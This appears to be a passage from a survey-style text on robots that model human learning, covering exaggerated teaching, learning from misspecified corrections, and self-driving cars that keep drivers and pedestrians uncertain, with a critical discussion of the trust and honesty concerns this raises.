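A robot can also plan for a range of learning rules. Suppose learning rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 are equally likely, and the robot must decide in advance how many times to show a lag of 2. The table gives the squared errors in the person's estimate, summed over 11 observations, with no penalty for exaggeration.

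| Exaggerated tries | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.2 | Rate 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.84 | 1.76 | 0.33 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 3.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.13 |

Two exaggerated tries give the lowest average error. They also keep the fast learner's total error no higher than it would be when learning alone, while three tries would triple that person's error. The robot can benefit from considering all three learners without identifying which one it is working with.

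Two studies have tested versions of this idea with people, though neither involved teaching. The robot that carried a table with a partner kept a belief about that person's adaptability, and the car in the 20-person driving study treated both strategy and response rule as uncertain. The idea also works only if the range of rules considered includes one close to the person's actual rule, as the alternating driver shows.

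Fitting a model to each person would reduce the need to hedge. Tian and colleagues warn that their average model may fail for people unlike those in its training data. They suggest training a model on many people and then adapting it to each new user, but leave this to future work. The treadmill experiment that fitted a learning model to each walker produced smaller gains than predicted, probably because people's learning parameters changed during the experiment, so a personal model can become outdated. A fast learner may also finish learning before the robot has enough data to fit a model to them.

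### Doing less when the model may be wrong

A robot can respond to poor predictions by relying less on its model. This has been tested on robots that learn what people want from physical corrections. In one example, a person pushes a robot arm away from herself, but the robot's model has no term for distance from people. The push also happens to change the arm's distance from the table, so the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, propose that the robot estimate how relevant each correction is to the objectives it can represent, and learn less from corrections that fit those objectives poorly. This reduced unintended learning in a study where people worked with a real robot arm.

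*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) gives a similar example with a coffee mug. The person pushes the arm to keep the mug upright, but the robot considers only the mug's height above the table. If it treats the pushes as corrections to the height, it keeps changing the height back and forth, which the person didn't ask for. If it detects that its model explains the pushes poorly, it changes much less, though it still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright.

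A teaching robot could likewise exaggerate less when a person's gestures look improbable under the learning rule it assumes. None of these experiments tested this on people, and it might not help the fast learner in the arm example. Under the expected learning rate of 0.2, the two gestures past the cup had probabilities of 35% and 79%, so neither would have looked unusual. The robot would have finished exaggerating by the time a clear mismatch appeared.

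The alternative is to choose, in advance, an assumption that does little harm if it is wrong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies this choice for robots that learn objectives from people. A literal person acts to achieve the objective, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that inform the robot. Milli and Dragan prove that when the robot and the person share a payoff, treating people as literal is more robust to mistakes about which kind they are. Experiments with human data supported this result.

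They didn't study robots that teach, but the same reasoning applies to the lagging arm. One exaggerated try leaves a person further from the truth than learning alone would only if their learning rate is above two-thirds. With three tries, the threshold is 0.31. But a person with a rate of 0.1 gets less than half as much benefit from one try as from three.

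## Slowing learning down to keep a person uncertain

A robot that teaches does better as the person's predictions improve, but one that competes with the person for the same gap in traffic may do worse, because someone who knows what the robot will do can take advantage of it.

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game in which a person and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. In each of 20 rounds, whichever car started closer to the bridge had the right of way, and people earned more money the sooner they crossed. For 18 participants, the self-driving car always backed off to avoid a collision. Sixteen of them went first at least once when the car had the right of way, and all sixteen did it again. Only 32% of this group later described their own driving as fair.

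Similar things happen on real streets. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes people who get in the way of Waymo robotaxis, which won't move when someone is too close. In one case, a man punched at the windows of a car with three passengers inside. The incident lasted six minutes, and the car drove off only once he had stepped far enough away.

A little doubt may be enough to prevent this. The driver in the earlier example gained 10 points by passing a car that yielded and lost 100 by passing one that didn't. If the car always yields, the driver should always pass. But if it holds its course one time in ten and the driver can't tell when, passing loses 1 point on average, so the driver should wait. The car then goes first, even though it would have yielded nine times out of ten.

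### Measuring uncertainty

*Entropy* measures how uncertain someone is about an outcome. If a driver thinks a car will yield with probability p, the entropy of that belief is

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the driver is sure either way and peaks at 1 when p is 50%. The table applies this to the same driver.

| Believed chance that the car yields | Entropy | Expected gain from passing | Better choice |
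|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −100 | Wait |
| 50% | 1 | −45 | Wait |
| 90% | 0.47 | −1 | Wait |
| 95% | 0.29 | 4.5 | Pass |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | Pass |

Entropy alone doesn't determine what this driver should do. It is 0 in both the first and last rows, but the driver waits in one and passes in the other. A car could therefore keep the driver waiting by making it clear that it never yields. However, a car that has to avoid collisions must sometimes yield, and people will find this out when they insist on going first.

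Keeping someone uncertain is also slightly different from slowing their learning. Suppose a driver starts with a 50% estimate that a car will yield and, after each encounter, moves that estimate a quarter of the way toward 100% if the car yielded or toward 0% if it went first. If the car always yields, the estimate passes 91% after six encounters. If the car alternates between yielding and going first, the estimate eventually swings between about 43% and 57%, so its entropy stays close to 1 bit. But a driver who spots the pattern has no uncertainty left. If the car chooses at random, even a driver who has learned the exact odds can't tell what it will do next.

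### Three changes to the leader-follower game

In the study where drivers yielded less and less, the robot car planned as the leader in a Stackelberg game. In the same paper, Sagheb and colleagues tried three ways to make such a car harder to anticipate.

The simplest method is to add random noise to each planned action. The noise must be small enough that the car's reward will probably stay above a minimum the designer sets, so that a random swerve doesn't cause a crash.

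Another method rewards the car for varying its path:

total reward = usual reward + λ × entropy of the path

λ is the weight given to variety. This entropy takes too long to calculate while driving, so the car approximates it by the logarithm of the distance between the new path and the most similar path it has stored.

The remaining method replaces the entropy of the path with the entropy of the person's belief at the next encounter. The car's reward has one part for its task, such as slowing the driver down, and another for coordination, such as avoiding a collision. The model driver is unsure about the coordination part and treats the car as noisily rational:

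new probability of a coordination reward ∝ old probability × exp(what the car's behavior earns under that reward)

The car predicts this update and favors actions that leave the driver unsure whether it would move out of the way. Adding noise to the car's actions may not have this effect, because a car can wobble along a familiar path while still making it clear who will go first. In their later study with 20 drivers, Sagheb and colleagues found that they learned to get around a car with added noise, much as they did with the original car.

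The hard-to-predict car that planned for the driver's belief slowed all five kinds of simulated driver, each significantly more than the noisy car did. Two kinds imitated people, one responded to the car's plan, one expected the car to repeat its average path from the last three encounters, and one inferred the car's coordination reward with the rule above.

A drone using the same method spent less time backing up when it crossed paths with 11 people than the original drone, which always gave way at the same distance. The new drone switched at random between giving way only to people who came very close and also giving way to people further off. The time spent backing up therefore depended on the drone's rule as well as on people's behavior. A drone that always waited until people were very close might also have backed up less, but the study didn't include one. The study also didn't measure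 whether people trusted the drone.

### Choosing between influence and trust

BAIT, the controller by Mun and colleagues, can increase or reduce a driver's uncertainty. The robot car starts ahead of the driver and has to merge into their lane, which works only if the driver makes room. Let φ be the driver's slow belief about the car, interpreted as the probability that the car will yield.

To estimate φ and the fast strategy that it shapes, BAIT uses the two layers of weighted guesses described earlier, known as a *particle filter*. There are 20 guesses about φ, each with its own 50 guesses about the strategy. At each step, the filter does the following:

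1. It lets the guesses about φ drift slightly, with a 2% chance of a reset, and moves each strategy guess halfway toward the strategy that its φ implies, plus some noise.
2. It gives more weight to strategies that explain the driver's last five actions under the noisily rational action model, with the latest actions counting most.
3. It gives more weight to a guess about φ if its strategies explain those actions well, and if it agrees with the running estimate based on the gap between the cars. That estimate counts only when the cars are within 25 meters of each other and the robot is ahead.
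4. When too few guesses in a layer carry most of the weight, it draws a new set for that layer.

The planner then considers 100 candidate plans, each five seconds long. For each one, it predicts how an average driver would respond and what they would believe afterwards. It scores that belief with two costs:

influence cost = 0.8 × (1 − entropy)² + 0.2 × φ²

trust cost = 0.9 × entropy² + 0.1 × (1 − φ)²

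A setting between 0 and 1 weights the two costs, from pure trust at one end to pure influence at the other. Both apply only when the cars are close enough to negotiate. The table shows what the costs imply for four beliefs.

| Believed chance that the car yields (φ) | Entropy | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 33% | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
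| 90% | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The influence cost is lowest when φ is about 33%, meaning the driver is unsure but leans toward expecting the car to go first. The trust cost is lowest when the driver is certain that the car will yield. Unlike the 1-to-7 trust score in the table-clearing experiments, the trust cost doesn't depend on an estimate of the person's trust. It is lower when the car is predictable and, to a lesser extent, when it gives way, on the assumption that people trust a car that behaves like this.

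A separate limit covers risks to the task, including collisions and failed merges. For each plan, the planner adds one standard deviation of the task cost to the average task cost. If the sum exceeds 2.5, the planner adds a penalty of a billion, which effectively rules the plan out. The car can therefore pursue influence or trust only through plans that it predicts will be acceptable. Such a plan can still become dangerous if the prediction is wrong, for example when a driver accelerates unexpectedly.

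The adaptive version of BAIT chooses between pure trust and pure influence before each encounter. It uses influence if fewer than 60% of the last five merges succeeded or if it estimates that φ is above 70%, and trust otherwise.

### Progress, trust and comfort

Mun and colleagues first tested BAIT on 30 simulated drivers, with 20 encounters each. They measured how far the driver got, so a lower number means the car had more influence. They also tried a predictable but assertive car, which combined the trust cost's penalty for entropy with the influence cost's penalty for seeming likely to yield.

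| Robot car | Simulated driver's progress |
|---|---|
| Pure influence | 1534 |
| Pure trust | 1958 |
| Predictable but assertive | 1963 |

The adaptive car fell between pure influence and pure trust and differed significantly from both. Because the assertive car had no more influence than the trusting one, Mun and colleagues conclude that the car's predictability matters, rather than which way the driver expects it to act.

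Thirty people then drove in a simulator, with 20 encounters for each of the three versions of BAIT. Participants rated each car from 1 to 7, and the table gives the medians.

| Statement | Trust | Adaptive | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| I felt comfortable driving alongside it | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| It made me feel tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People got further with the trust version, increasingly so as the encounters went on. The adaptive car held them back significantly more than the trust version did (p < 0.01), and did not differ significantly from the pure influence car (p = 0.811). People trusted the adaptive car more than the pure influence car (p = 0.0128, against a threshold of 0.0167 corrected for multiple comparisons).

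However, people were significantly less comfortable with both the adaptive and the influence versions than with the trust version (p < 0.005). They also found the adaptive car harder to anticipate than the trust version, with median ratings of 4 and 6 (p = 0.003). Switching modes made people distrust the car less but didn't lead most of them to trust it, since a trust rating of 3 is below the middle of the scale.

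### What the tests assumed

Much of the result for the assertive car comes from how the simulated driver was programmed. Mun and colleagues made the driver cautious when the entropy of its belief was above 0.75 and aggressive when the entropy stayed below 0.70 for six steps. In terms of probability, this means the driver is cautious when φ is between about 21% and 79%, and turns aggressive if φ stays below about 19% or above about 81%. A driver who is 95% sure that the car won't yield therefore becomes aggressive, although the driver in the passing example would wait. Under this rule, a car that makes itself predictable provokes aggression regardless of what the driver expects it to do.

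Mun and colleagues based the rule on earlier findings that people exploit predictable robots and become careful when unsure. But the predictable drone in that work always gave way to anyone who came close enough, so people could exploit it. Those findings provide no evidence about how people respond to a robot that predictably goes first.

The simulated driver also updated their belief with the same kind of running average as the filter, which made the belief easier to track. The test was not entirely circular, because the filter had no information about the entropy thresholds and still had to follow the sudden strategy changes they caused.

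Nobody knows the true value of either hidden variable for real drivers, so Mun and colleagues computed labels from the recorded driving. They looked for beliefs and strategies that explained the driver's actions, while keeping each strategy close to what the belief implies in BAIT's model and each belief close to the filter's running estimate. The filter's mean squared error for strategy was 0.01 to 0.02 on these labels, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for simulated drivers, whose strategy was known exactly. The error was probably lower for real drivers because the labels and the filter share the same assumptions, not because real people are easier to track than simulated ones.

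Predictions of the drivers' motion don't depend on these labels and were about as accurate for real drivers as for simulated ones. This supports using the model to plan, but it isn't evidence that the model correctly estimates what people believe.

The 30 participants' ratings and progress are stronger evidence, because nobody programmed how people would respond. But the trust version was both more predictable and more willing to give way, so people might have trusted it for either reason. Mun and colleagues could have separated these explanations by testing the predictable but assertive car with people, but they tested it only in simulation. The ten merges with real vehicles had no other controller for comparison, so they mainly show that BAIT can run in real time.

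### What people are entitled to know

People near a robot need to predict its behavior to stay safe. A pedestrian who can't tell whether a car will stop can't judge whether a gap is large enough to cross. The belief-based method goes further than varying the car's timing, because it tries to leave people unsure whether the robot wants to avoid a collision. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot may mislead people. People also can't consent to a risk whose size the robot conceals, and most people who share a road with a robot car never chose to deal with it. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, write that critics can call this reliance on unpredictability strategic dishonesty.

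The reply is that a car everyone can predict may never get its turn, as on the one-lane bridge. But a designer can publish the odds of each action and leave only the individual decision uncertain, as with a coin toss.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) took roughly this approach with a real vehicle. At each step, the vehicle and the pedestrian each go fast or slow. The vehicle chooses at random and is more likely to yield as the two get closer, but there is always some chance that it won't. Written instructions told the 27 participants that the vehicle would change its speed either to let them pass or to try to pass first, but not how likely each was. Each participant crossed 20 times, and the pedestrian went first in 57% of the recorded conflicts.

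The model fitted their behavior well, but the fit implied that they treated a collision or near miss as no worse than losing 3 seconds. This is probably because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 meters per second and had a safety operator on board. Three crossings ended in emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator. Soni and Fox didn't compare the vehicle with one that always yields, so the experiment doesn't show how much time the vehicle saved by keeping pedestrians uncertain.

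Peng and colleagues propose that the car announce a rule for signaling. In their example, the car intends to go first in 20% of encounters and always edges forward when it does. It also edges forward in about 22% of the encounters in which it intends to stop. This makes the signal just reliable enough that a driver who partly trusts it is better off waiting. In simulation, there were no collisions, and drivers waited in 38% of encounters.

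But announcing a rule doesn't guarantee that it serves the driver. With Peng and colleagues' payoffs, a car that edged forward only when it intended to go would also avoid every collision. Drivers would average 0.80 points per encounter instead of 0.45, because the extra waiting happens only when the car was going to stop anyway. Peng and colleagues haven't tested the rule with people.

A car can also discourage exploitation by being predictable. In the bridge experiment, another 37 people met a car that honked and backed off when someone took its turn, then retaliated in the next round by blocking the bridge for about 18 seconds. This kept the person's payment to about 2 cents instead of a possible 13. If the person drove fairly in that round, the car cooperated again in the one after. Of the 31 people who took this car's turn at least once, 14 never did it again, whereas all 16 people who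 took the turn of the car that only backed off did it again (p = 0.0016). Most participants in both groups described the car as fair, and the groups did not differ significantly.

The horn and the retaliation always came together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Blocking a real bridge would also delay other people. The experiment does show that people exploit a car that always gives way, and that a car can reduce this without hiding its rule. In the BAIT study, drivers were less comfortable with a car that kept them uncertain. No study here compared uncertainty with a firm rule that people understand by testing both with people, so we don't yet know which maintains influence better.
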